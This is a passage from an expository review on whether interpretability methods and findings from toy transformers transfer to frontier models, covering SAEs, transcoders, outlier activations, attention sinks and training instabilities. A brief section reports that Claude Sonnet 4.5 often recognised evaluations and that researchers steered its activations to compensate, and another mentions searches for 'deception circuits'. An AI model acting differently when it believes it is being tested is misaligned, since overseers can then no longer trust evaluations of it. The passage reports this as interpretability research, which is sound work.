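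The transcoder's output vectors had a cosine score of 0.709, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the SAE's scored 0.465, or about 62 degrees. Random directions would score roughly 0.23, because each true vector has 8,192 chances of a good match. Both methods therefore did better than chance, but even the transcoder's typical match was far from exact. The SAE scored poorly even though this layer fits its assumptions perfectly, since every output is a sum of exactly eight vectors from a fixed list.

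### How true is the ground truth?

Both methods used lists that matched the layer's true width and sparsity, with 8,192 entries and eight active at a time. Nobody knows those numbers for a frontier model. The researchers also tried four and 16 active entries, as well as the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, and the transcoder scored higher every time. With four active entries, it scored 0.661 and the SAE 0.378. So the ranking doesn't depend on knowing the true sparsity, but it could still depend on knowing the true width, which the researchers never varied.

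The test may also favour transcoders, because each transcoder entry works like one of the layer's neurons, reading one direction from the input and writing another to the output. The researchers reply that the transcoder kept its lead when they gave it a different rule from the layer's for selecting active entries. But the transcoder and the layer still have much the same form, and the MLPs of most large models aren't limited to a few active neurons. It is reasonable to expect transcoders to describe what a large model's MLP computes better than SAEs do, but the gap will probably be a different size.

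The eight vectors are certainly the ones that the layer adds up, but it is less certain that each neuron corresponds to one meaningful feature. The descriptions failed on nearly three of every 20 examples on average, possibly because they were poor or because some neurons have more than one meaning. If the model spreads a feature over two neurons, an SAE that finds the combined direction may have identified the feature correctly but would still score lower for missing both neurons. The model's attention heads don't have visible units like these, so it provides no ground truth for methods that study attention.

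### Turning sparse neurons into dense ones

Frontier models don't have such neatly separated neurons, so the researchers also studied a dense layer doing the same work. They used distillation, training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons (the student) to reproduce the sparse middle layer's (the teacher's) output from its input. The student had an eighth as many neurons as the teacher and approximated it well.

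For each sparse neuron, the researchers measured how active every dense neuron was, on average, when that sparse neuron was on. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's activity. This fits the eightfold compression, since 20 × 8 = 160.

One dense neuron combined four largely unrelated sparse neurons, which respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to use the same dense neurons. The weights also reflected this mixing. An average of the sparse neurons' weight vectors, in proportion to their contributions, had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled data.

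Earlier demonstrations of such mixing mostly used invented features, whereas here the features came from training on text. But the student learned only to copy a layer that was already sparse. An ordinary language model has no sparse teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that each of its neurons mixes 150 cleaner ones. The student could also serve as a harder test of interpretability methods, since a researcher could train a transcoder on the dense layer and check whether the transcoder recovers the sparse layer's 8,192 neurons.

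### Parameter decomposition, from toy tasks to a language model

Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts that each do a small piece of the computation, is one of the most visible examples of a method moving from toy models to language models. Its early versions identified known mechanisms in toy models, even when a mechanism was spread across several neurons or heads or the network represented features in superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, applied a new version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

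The method looks for parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be simple, and only a few should be necessary for any one input. A small network estimates which parts are necessary. Removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, should not change the model's output.

The first obstacle was size, because splitting a network of 67 million weights into 10,000 parts would take 670 billion numbers if each part were as large as the network. Braun and colleagues kept the smaller parts introduced in an earlier version of the method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition. Each part is the product of a column and a row of numbers, so it responds to one direction in its input and produces output along another. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, a part needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

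The new version mainly changes how training checks that the unnecessary parts really are unnecessary. The earlier version removed random amounts of them. Braun and colleagues added an adversary that searches for the removals that do the most damage. Suppose there are 100 such parts, half of which each raise the score of the right answer by 0.1 while the other half each lower it by 0.1. Removing a random fraction of each part typically changes the score by about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel out, while an adversary that removes only the 50 helpful parts lowers it by 5. Adding the adversary addresses the weakness that let pruning find unfaithful circuits in weight-sparse models.

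They also penalized parts that were necessary too often, to make the method less likely to merge separate mechanisms into one part. They say this penalty and their other training objectives worked well enough, but they aren't confident that these are the best choices.

The new method gave a better trade-off than transcoders between using few parts and reproducing the model's output, under standard training objectives. Its parts were about as interpretable as those of transcoders, and some described computations that several attention heads carry out together. The researchers also used what they had learned to rewrite the part of the model that predicts emoticons, and the model's behaviour changed as intended.

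These results are encouraging, but they are a different kind of evidence from the toy results. Researchers could compare the parts found in the toy models with known mechanisms. The language model's mechanisms weren't known in advance, so Braun and colleagues had to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the output survived the adversary's removals. The emoticon edit is particularly useful because it tests a prediction about the model, though only for one small behaviour. The earlier version's success on toy tasks also didn't mean it was ready for a language model. The next step up is much larger, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 24,000 times as many parameters as this language model.

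### Do toy tests rank methods correctly?

A toy test could still be useful if it only identified the better of two methods. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), makes it possible to check whether a toy test does this. They ran ten variants of circuit-finding methods on the sentence about John and Mary, using GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 and a network they trained in the style of InterpBench, whose circuit is known.

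For the known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The language models have no true circuit to compare against, so their score measures how much the circuits a method finds, across a range of sizes, differ in behaviour from the full model. On this score, 0 is best.

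| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the activation on each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimating the effect of each swap from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| The same, but with average activations | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| A more careful gradient estimate | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learning which connections to remove | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
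| Comparing vectors without any intervention | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Across all ten variants, the rank correlation between the known-circuit scores and the language-model scores is about −0.1 for GPT-2 and 0.6 for Qwen-2.5, where 1 means the same order. The correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 is only 0.3. The toy network therefore predicted the ranking on GPT-2 poorly, but it predicted the ranking on Qwen-2.5 better than GPT-2 did. These correlations are rough because the ten variants are related and several of their scores are nearly tied.

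The first row is evidence against the argument that a method which fails on a toy model will fail on a real one. Swapping activations one connection at a time did worse than random scores on the toy model's known circuit, yet it had the best score on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and note that testing connections one at a time can miss what happens when several change together.

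Some of the disagreement may come from the scores rather than the models. Using average activations helped slightly on the known circuit but hurt results badly on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues expected methods that swap in activations from other prompts to do better on language models, because the score for those models uses the same kind of swap. Matching a model's behaviour after such swaps is not quite the same as finding its true circuit.

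Toy and real tests agree better on broader comparisons. In another part of the benchmark, researchers tried to find where models store a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They moved the supposed variable from one prompt to another and counted how often the answer changed as it should. For answer positions in Google's Gemma 2, a method trained to find the variable succeeded 76% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63% for individual dimensions of the model's vectors and 54% for SAE features. In SynthSAEBench, classifiers trained on correct labels also beat the SAEs. Both tests suggest that a researcher who already knows what to look for shouldn't rely on an SAE to find it.

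Tests on real models can't settle every comparison, because the usual measures of SAE quality are doubtful. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored about the same as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), detecting concepts with a few latents (0.69 vs. 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 vs. 0.72). A good score on these measures therefore doesn't show that an SAE has learned the model's features.

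One of these versions may have learned real features, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That would be a closer match than the SAE typically achieved in the Sparse Transformer. The versions with completely fixed directions or activation patterns are therefore the stricter test.

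Researchers can use synthetic data with known features to test the measures instead of the SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) did this for several measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

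Chanin built a perfect sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the known features of synthetic data, and it scored lower on this measure of SAE quality than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When he switched off 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores, with a correlation of −0.64. On Gemma 2, scores on the 500-latent version also fell as SAEs trained, as if training made them worse, so the measure showed the same fault in both the toy test and the real model. But with ten latents, the measure's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic data, so a researcher who tried only one variant could have trusted it.

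A version of sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a concept, was the measure that held up best on Gemma 2. It used 113 data sets, while the older version used five. Sparse probing also generally followed the true quality of the SAEs in the synthetic tests. However, it had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design.

When Chanin compared four very different SAEs on Gemma 2, the rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44. For four variants of the Matryoshka design, the average was 0.08. When SAEs are this similar, measures on the real model don't agree on a ranking that a toy test could reproduce. Synthetic data can still show which variant recovers more of the known features, but this is a reason to choose that variant for a language model only if it keeps its advantage when the researcher changes the assumptions behind the data.

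## Which properties of frontier models do small models lack?

An interpretability method can pass every test on a small model and still fail on a frontier model because the frontier model has a property the small one lacks. A researcher's options depend on why the property is missing. Some properties appear only as models grow, so no small model can be used to study them. Others come from a design or training choice that a researcher could copy at almost any size. A few appear in small models only under unusual conditions, such as a very high learning rate (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights). The evidence that a property appears only in larger models is often weaker than it looks.

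### The 6.7-billion-parameter threshold

In many language models, a few dimensions of the residual stream have values far larger than all the others. These outlier activations interfere with quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits.

The simplest 8-bit method multiplies every number by 127, divides by the largest absolute value and rounds to a whole number. For 0.2, −0.6 and 1, this gives 25, −76 and 127, and reversing the steps recovers the originals to within about 0.003. Adding an outlier, 60, to the list makes the method much less accurate for the other numbers. The first three become 0, −1 and 2, which convert back to 0, −0.47 and 0.94.

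In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked for outlier dimensions in ten language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the positions in a text. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected positions from 35% to 75%. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions.

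The models depended heavily on these dimensions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by 600–1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. The researchers therefore kept the outlier dimensions at 16 bits and rounded everything else to 8. The table gives perplexities for one family of models, where lower is better.

| Parameters | Full precision | Simple 8-bit method | 8 bits, with outliers at 16 |
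|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

With simple rounding, the largest model does worse than one a tenth of its size. Still, several details of the same work suggest that outliers also occur in small models and can be studied there.

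The jump looks sudden only when outliers are plotted against the number of parameters. They increase smoothly, and without exception, as perplexity falls. Dettmers and colleagues therefore suggest that size is only one of several factors, along with the amount and quality of training data. The models on either side of the jump also came from different developers. EleutherAI trained the 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, and Meta trained the 6.7-billion-parameter one, so some of the difference could come from their training methods.

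Small models also had outliers, which appeared in some layers and for some texts. The researchers set their thresholds so that the smallest model would have exactly one outlier. As the first row of the table shows, simple rounding harmed that model the most.

### Size or training?

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, separated the effects of size and training by keeping the architecture fixed and changing one training choice at a time. In models with 6 billion parameters, 8-bit rounding lowered average performance by 0.09% with strong weight decay (0.1) and by 1.36% with weak weight decay (0.001). Limiting the size of each training update also reduced this drop.

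The number format used in training also mattered. Models trained in fp16 were far more sensitive to rounding than models trained in bf16. Both are common 16-bit formats, but bf16 uses 8 bits for the exponent instead of 5, so it covers a much wider range of magnitudes with less precision. The researchers then combined the best choices in a 52-billion-parameter model, which lost less than 0.3% of its average performance when rounded. OPT-66B, the closest in size among Meta's OPT models, had lost about 42% on three of the same tasks.

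This shows that a model well above the threshold needn't suffer from the problem, but not that size is irrelevant. Ahmadian and colleagues started with models of 410 million parameters, but 8-bit rounding did so little damage to them that the team moved to models of 6 billion. A researcher who had stayed at the smaller size might have concluded that weight decay and number format make no difference. The study also measured outliers only indirectly. The cutoff of 6 was too high for any of these models, and adjusted versions of the outlier count didn't clearly track the damage from rounding.

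More direct evidence comes from models with about 130 million parameters, where He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, could produce outliers and remove them. Their measure is

K = mean(sⱼ⁴) / (mean(sⱼ²))²

where sⱼ is the typical magnitude of dimension j over many inputs. If all the magnitudes are equal, K is 1. If one of 768 dimensions is 100 times larger than the rest, K is about 660.

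The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, had a large effect. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales the update of each weight separately. SOAP first rotates the coordinates, so no single weight or dimension has a special role. In a 125-million-parameter model with otherwise identical settings, switching from Adam to SOAP reduced K from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity after 8-bit rounding from 59.0 to 16.4.

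Normalisation was the other main cause. He et al. built a block without the usual normalisation layers, reduced each layer's contribution to the residual stream, and normalised the queries and keys to keep attention stable. At 7 billion parameters, slightly above the supposed threshold, a standard model reached a K of over 600, while the new design stayed below 10 with the same loss. However, they trained both models on only 6 billion tokens, very few for that size.

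Severe outliers therefore depend on a combination of normalisation and optimiser that a small model can also have. Training for longer makes them worse. *S2D* (2026) reports that outliers grew steadily from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three vision models with the same architecture but progressively more training. Their training recipes also differ in other ways, so duration may not be the only cause.

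Even the effect of weight decay may depend on the architecture. Many recent models use an MLP called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that weight decay makes these two projections point in the same direction over long training. Their product then grows with the square of the input, so an input ten times larger gives a product about a hundred times larger. The models of Ahmadian and colleagues used an older MLP without this multiplication, which may be why weight decay helped them without doing harm.

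A toy model without outliers can mislead interpretability researchers even if they never quantise anything. Suppose two activation vectors each have 767 unrelated values of magnitude about 1 and share one value of 60. The shared value contributes 3,600 to a squared length of 4,367, so the vectors' cosine similarity is about 0.82. With a similarity threshold that worked in the toy model, almost any two activations in the larger model would count as a match.

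### Do large models need their outliers?

"Massive activations" are rarer and more extreme than the outliers Dettmers and colleagues described. They affect only a few tokens, often including the first in a text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through models from the Llama and Qwen families. Llama 2 7B has 64 layers, counting attention layers and MLPs separately. The fourth writes the extreme values into the residual stream, where they stay almost unchanged until the 62nd cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign.

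The source is a SwiGLU MLP that works as an amplifier for one particular direction. Its output in an affected dimension is approximately

λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is the direction and λ is a very large number. All the affected dimensions have nearly the same s, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. An attention-only toy has no such amplifier, and a two-layer model has hardly any room between the layer that adds the values and the layer that removes them.

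These models can use tokens with massive activations as a constant. When a token's vector contains a few huge values, normalisation shrinks all the others almost to zero, so each later layer receives nearly the same input from these tokens whatever the text. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, however, changing the normalisation suppressed the massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text.

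*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues instead that outliers are functional and that removing them harms the model. Outliers rescale the other values through normalisation, and the paper argues that training needs some way of doing this. But it also finds that a model with explicit gates for rescaling can have smaller outliers and perform as well or better. The two papers agree that other designs can work without large outliers, but disagree about whether what those outliers do is necessary. Both positions are compatible with the enormous damage that Dettmers and colleagues saw, because they removed outliers from trained models that had come to depend on them.

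Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) found that outliers were becoming less of a problem for quantisation and predicted that this would continue. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) still found outliers in every model it examined, and they were especially pronounced in the deeper layers of Llama 3 and Falcon. A toy model without outliers therefore misrepresents most of these models, but it may better represent a future model whose designers have removed them.

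### Attention sinks in a copying task

Massive activations usually occur on attention sinks, which are tokens that many heads attend to strongly even though they contain nothing relevant. The sink is typically the first token of a text. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues described attended to the first token when the text contained no earlier copy of the current token.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) reproduced attention sinks in transformers of one to three layers, using an artificial task. The vocabulary has 64 characters, and each sequence begins with a special start token. After most characters, the next one follows the statistics of character pairs in Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the network has to repeat the character that came just before it. After "he", for example, the next character is "h".

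In the one-layer network, the MLP learned the pair statistics and the attention head learned to copy. At a trigger, the head attends to the previous character. At other characters, copying would not help, but the head's attention weights must still sum to one. Most of the weight goes to the start token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head's output is almost zero. Guo and colleagues call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

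The sink and the small value vector reinforce each other during training. As the start token receives more attention at positions where the head should do nothing, training pushes its value vector to shrink further. The smaller vector makes the start token a better place for unwanted attention. Replacing softmax, the function that makes attention sum to one, with a ReLU eliminated the sinks. In deeper networks, the start token also developed very large activations, which disappeared when Adam was replaced with a simpler optimiser.

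Large models behaved similarly. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 16 is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text. During the training of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the start token's value vectors shrank and its activations grew at a steady rate, as in the toy. The toy had also pointed to a pattern that earlier papers hadn't described, in which all ordinary tokens end up giving the start token nearly the same attention score, and OLMo showed this too. Only one of the four quantitative comparisons was inconclusive. The sink's lead over other tokens grew with the logarithm of training time in theory and in the toy, but it was unclear from the OLMo data whether it does so in a large model.

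The evidence for this toy model is unusually good because it includes both a mechanism and measurable predictions about training. But the model explains sinks in heads that are sometimes inactive, and large models may also use sinks for other purposes. Sun and colleagues found that sinks adjust how much each head contributes and steer some heads towards nearby words. In their experiments, the size of the heads and the lengths of the training texts largely determined whether sinks formed. The copying task doesn't reproduce the range of text lengths used to train a large model.

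Text length matters partly because softmax requires larger score gaps to concentrate attention when there are more tokens. To give 99% of its attention to one token among ten, an attention head must score that token about 6.8 higher than the others. The gap rises to 11.5 among a thousand tokens and 18.4 among a million. A toy model that reads short texts can therefore ignore irrelevant tokens with much smaller score gaps than a model that reads whole books. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* identifies this pressure towards extreme scores as a source of outliers.

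The newest designs may have less need for sinks. Sirovatka and colleagues designed Trinity Large to multiply each head's output by gates between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current input. If the gates are close to 0, the head writes almost nothing wherever it attends. They cite earlier work in which such gates reduced sinks and overly large activations. Trinity Large could still have dormant heads like those in the toy model, but their attention patterns might not reveal them.

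### A high learning rate in place of a large model

The copying task brings out a property of large models by changing the data. Changing the training conditions can bring out another, instability, in which a training run gets worse or fails. Teams that trained very large models had reported instabilities that never occurred in smaller models with the same settings, and few researchers can afford to repeat runs that large. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced two of these instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate.

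In a vision model with 22 billion parameters, attention scores grew until each head attended to a single token and training failed. A score is the product of a query and a key, so if both double in length, the score quadruples. Wortsman and colleagues saw the same growth in small models at high learning rates. Larger models failed at lower learning rates, which is why raising the rate in a small model can imitate an increase in size. Normalising queries and keys before comparing them, which fixed the problem in the 22-billion-parameter model, worked equally well in the small ones.

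The researchers measured sensitivity to the learning rate by averaging how far a model's final loss was above its best loss over seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They counted the loss of a failed run as no higher than that of an untrained model. For example, an untrained model might have a loss of 10. If five runs reach the best loss of 3, one reaches 3.7 and one fails, the sensitivity is (0.7 + 7) / 7 = 1.1. Sensitivity increased with model size even when the researchers normalised queries and keys, and it increased faster with depth than with width.

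The second instability affects the scores for the next token. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as −98 and −99. The ordinary loss therefore does nothing to stop all the scores from drifting together. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, they became extremely negative towards the end of training. The remedy, again from a large model, is to add a penalty of

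0.0001 · (log Z)²

where Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores. The penalty is about 0.0005 for scores of 2 and 1, and 0.95 for −98 and −99.

The most convincing part of this work is a prediction, since similar symptoms could have different causes in small and large models. In the researchers' runs, every model whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 failed. They fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained it, it failed as expected, with a maximum score close to the predicted value. When they forced a network with 10 million parameters to have scores that large, its loss became worse than that of a model with no attention or MLP layers at all.

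The same approach exposed a poorly documented problem with the Adam optimizer. Adam divides a running average of each gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁸. If a gradient holds steady at 10⁻⁶, the result is 0.99. At 10⁻⁸ it is 0.5, and at 10⁻⁹ it is only 0.09, so the weight hardly changes. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that gradients shrink towards ε as models grow. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss in the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

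Small models can show these instabilities too. Size changes the conditions under which training fails, but a researcher can reach those conditions in other ways, such as by raising the learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues limit this conclusion to slow failures. They didn't study sudden loss spikes like those in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which its developers connected to extreme values in the expert layers. Their small models had no expert layers, so raising the learning rate couldn't have reproduced that cause.

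By 2026, normalising queries and keys had become a common precaution. Sirovatka and colleagues did so in Trinity Large partly because large attention scores are more of a concern with Muon, the newer optimiser they used, than with Adam. How well a small model predicts its target model's stability therefore also depends on whether the two use the same optimiser.

### Instability among the experts

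Trinity Large's routers also became unstable in its first runs, a problem that the smaller Trinity models apparently didn't have. Sirovatka and colleagues built Trinity Nano (6 billion parameters) and Trinity Mini (26 billion) partly to test the design and training recipe for Trinity Large (400 billion). Both smaller models balanced their experts by the usual method of raising and lowering biases in fixed-size steps.

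A bias that moves in fixed steps can't settle on the right value. If the ideal bias is 0.25 and each step is 0.1, the bias climbs to 0.2 and then keeps switching between 0.2 and 0.3. Every expert in a layer adds this unnecessary movement, and having four times as many experts doubles the combined size of the steps. Sirovatka and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the instability. They replaced the fixed steps with ones that shrink as the load evens out, and averaged them over time. All three models then finished training without a loss spike.

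This may be a real effect of size, or more precisely of the number of experts, but the evidence is limited. The new balancing rule was one of several measures used to stabilise the run, so its contribution is unclear. If the explanation is right, a researcher could perhaps reproduce the problem in a small model with many tiny experts, much as a high learning rate reproduces other instabilities there.

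### Adding experts and compressed attention to small models

Small models can include expert routing, and leaving it out changes what a researcher can conclude about individual neurons. If a neuron in one expert detects German words but the router sends half of all German text to other experts, the neuron will look like an unreliable German detector, even though it responds correctly to all the text it receives. To interpret the neuron, a researcher needs to know which text the router sent to its expert as well as when the neuron was active.

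Routing could also affect superposition. In the earlier example of two features that share one dimension, the network fails only when both are active. If the router sent inputs with the first feature to one expert and inputs with the second to another, each expert would handle only one of the features and could represent it without interference. This prediction comes from the toy model's equations and assumes that the router separates features in this way. Routing also wouldn't reduce superposition in the residual stream, because all the experts write to the same dimensions.

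Compressed attention raises a similar question about induction heads. DeepSeek-V3 computes the keys and values of all the heads in a layer from one short vector per token, so long texts require less memory. If an induction head's keys come from this vector, the vector has to retain the label that identifies the previous token.

In 2026, a researcher tested this kind of design in a 24-layer transformer with 114 million parameters, which compresses a 512-dimensional residual stream into 128 numbers before computing keys and values. The model did form induction heads. Five of its 192 heads had high induction scores, all in layer 12. The researcher suggests they formed together because heads in the same layer share a compressed vector, but he didn't test this.

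The compressed vector kept information about character names but lost some information about position. A simple classifier predicted whether a token was part of a character's name with 95.5% accuracy from either the compressed vector or the full residual stream. When it predicted which of 16 sections of the text a token came from, its accuracy was 21.7% from the compressed vector and 37.2% from the residual stream, compared with 6.25% for guessing. This loss makes sense because rotary encoding supplies positions to the attention heads separately.

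These results come from a single training run on a model fine-tuned on children's stories. There was no matching model with ordinary attention. Trott's comparison of random seeds suggests that the layer number in particular may differ in another run. The findings also don't carry over directly to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the small model compresses each token separately and never merges neighbouring ones.

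### Reasoning in steps

Post-training is harder to add to a small model than mixture-of-experts layers or a new form of attention. Its effects are most visible in reasoning models, which, as Sirovatka and colleagues note, may write tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of intermediate work before they answer. A small transformer can also learn to write out steps, but it normally learns this by imitating examples, whereas frontier developers also reward their models for successful answers.

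Suppose a researcher trains a small transformer to add three-digit numbers by writing out each step. For 734 + 567, the model adds 4 and 7, writes 1 and carries 1, then continues to the left until it reaches 1,301. It becomes nearly perfect on new three-digit sums, but on four-digit sums it writes steps that look just as orderly and lead to wrong answers.

The experiment would show that a network can produce correct-looking steps without having learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length, so fluent intermediate steps aren't enough to show that a large model reasons in a general way. But it would not show that large models only imitate the steps in their training data. The small network saw one kind of problem at one length, whereas a frontier model has seen arithmetic in many forms, and reinforcement learning may have favoured procedures that work on a wide range of problems.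 Either difference could change the result, so the claim about large models fails the dependence test until someone checks it on a larger model.

The small network's success on three-digit sums wouldn't transfer to a frontier model either. The network might add correctly by following the steps it writes, or it might compute the answer internally and write the steps only because its examples contained them. The researcher could check by changing a carried 1 to a 0 partway through and seeing whether the final answer changes. The researcher could also run this test directly on an open-weight reasoning model.

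Testing a model on unfamiliar problems is harder at scale. The researcher knows every sum the small transformer was trained on, and so can test it on sums it has never seen. Outsiders can't check DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data in the same way. If the model solves a problem that seems new, it may have seen a close variant, and if it fails, the problem may be hard for reasons unrelated to novelty. The researcher has more control with the small model because its training data are so unlike a frontier model's.

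## How should researchers record and justify a model's departures?

The artificial training data that make a small arithmetic network easy to test also make it unlike a frontier model. Researchers accept such departures because a small model may be easier to take apart, have a known right answer, or allow full control over the training data. They can also use one to prove that a mechanism is possible, and many expect large models to learn the same mechanisms. These reasons support different claims, and a researcher can have a good reason for using a toy model without having any evidence about the frontier model it represents.

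### What each reason can support

Researchers may choose a model because it is tractable. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) adds that most users of frontier models see only text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so many academics study small open models and hope that their findings generalize. These are good reasons to study a smaller model, but they aren't evidence that it resembles a frontier model, so on their own they support only claims about the smaller model.

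Testing a method on a network whose answers are known supports claims about how well the method works on that network, but not on others. For example, swapping activations one connection at a time did badly on the toy network of Mueller and colleagues but very well on GPT-2.

Controlling the training data helps researchers support claims about cause and effect within a toy model. Guo and colleagues chose which characters their network had to copy, so they knew exactly when its attention head was not needed and could link those moments to attention sinks. A large model learns from many kinds of text at once, so the same cause may be only one of several.

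One example is enough to prove that a mechanism is possible. The toy model of superposition fits five features into two dimensions, which shows that networks can do this but not how often language models do. Failing to find a mechanism proves even less. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who search for "deception circuits" in a simpler proxy for a large model and find none. The large model may still have such circuits, because it may compute the same outputs in another way.

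Universality is a claim about the target, so it needs its own evidence. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, said in a 2023 interview (The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*) that he expects most mechanisms to stay the same if only the random seed changes. He said he doesn't know whether they would if the model became 100 times larger or got 100 times more data. Expecting universality is a good reason to look for a mechanism in a larger model, but researchers still have to check that it's there.

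### Nanda's case and his warning

Nanda has also argued for studying toy language models with only a few layers. He hopes to find circuits that recur in larger models, and recognisable patterns that make those circuits easier to spot. He also hopes to learn which concepts and tools work for reverse engineering, but he is less sure of this benefit because some techniques that work well in toy models seem to generalize less well.

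To help others test these ideas, he released 12 toy models with one to four layers, some with only attention and others with MLPs as well. A researcher who finds that a two-layer attention-only model makes a mistake can check whether a model with a third layer or with MLPs makes it too, which is an easy way to find out what the missing part does.

His main example is the induction head, which he helped find in a two-layer attention-only model. He told The Inside View that he had since found induction heads in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Outsiders can't check this informal report because the model is closed, but Chinchilla is much larger than the largest model in the published study, which had 13 billion parameters.

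In the same interview, Nanda described "a really crucial mistake". He said people drawn to AI safety by theoretical arguments often use toy models to develop elegant hypotheses about real models, and some write detailed research proposals that never include checking the hypothesis in a real language model. He says this mistake is common but gives no figures. His warning is compatible with his case for toy models, which he had always paired with careful testing of what generalizes.

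Nanda later moved further towards large models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team now starts with a problem in current models and chooses an objective task that measures progress on it. One example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when they were testing it. They subtracted a direction computed from the difference between prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user, which let them measure the model's behaviour more reliably. A two-layer transformer can't recognise a safety test, so no toy of that size could have helped with this problem.

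### The same argument in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also disagree about how much detail a model needs. Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024) observe in *Milking a spherical cow* that their field has tended to emphasise empirical models grounded in data that make testable predictions. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* defends much simpler models. Its example is Centaur, a language model with more than 70 billion parameters, which researchers used to model how people behave in tasks as simple as pressing a button when they see a certain colour. Networks with one to four neurons can solve many such tasks, so the essay questions what anyone learns from a model so much more complicated than the task.

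The essay also recommends toy models for developing methods. In one study, researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one part at a time gives a misleading picture of how a network works. They proposed silencing different combinations of parts and later applied this method to a model with 56 billion parameters. But the essay accepts that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as the way successive layers of a deep visual network detect edges, then shapes, then objects.

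Deciding which details to keep is harder. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that surprisingly few biological details matter, but those few matter a lot. Their examples include non-negative firing rates and limits on energy and space. When they combine such constraints with a task's requirements, the resulting models predict brain responses down to the tuning of single neurons.

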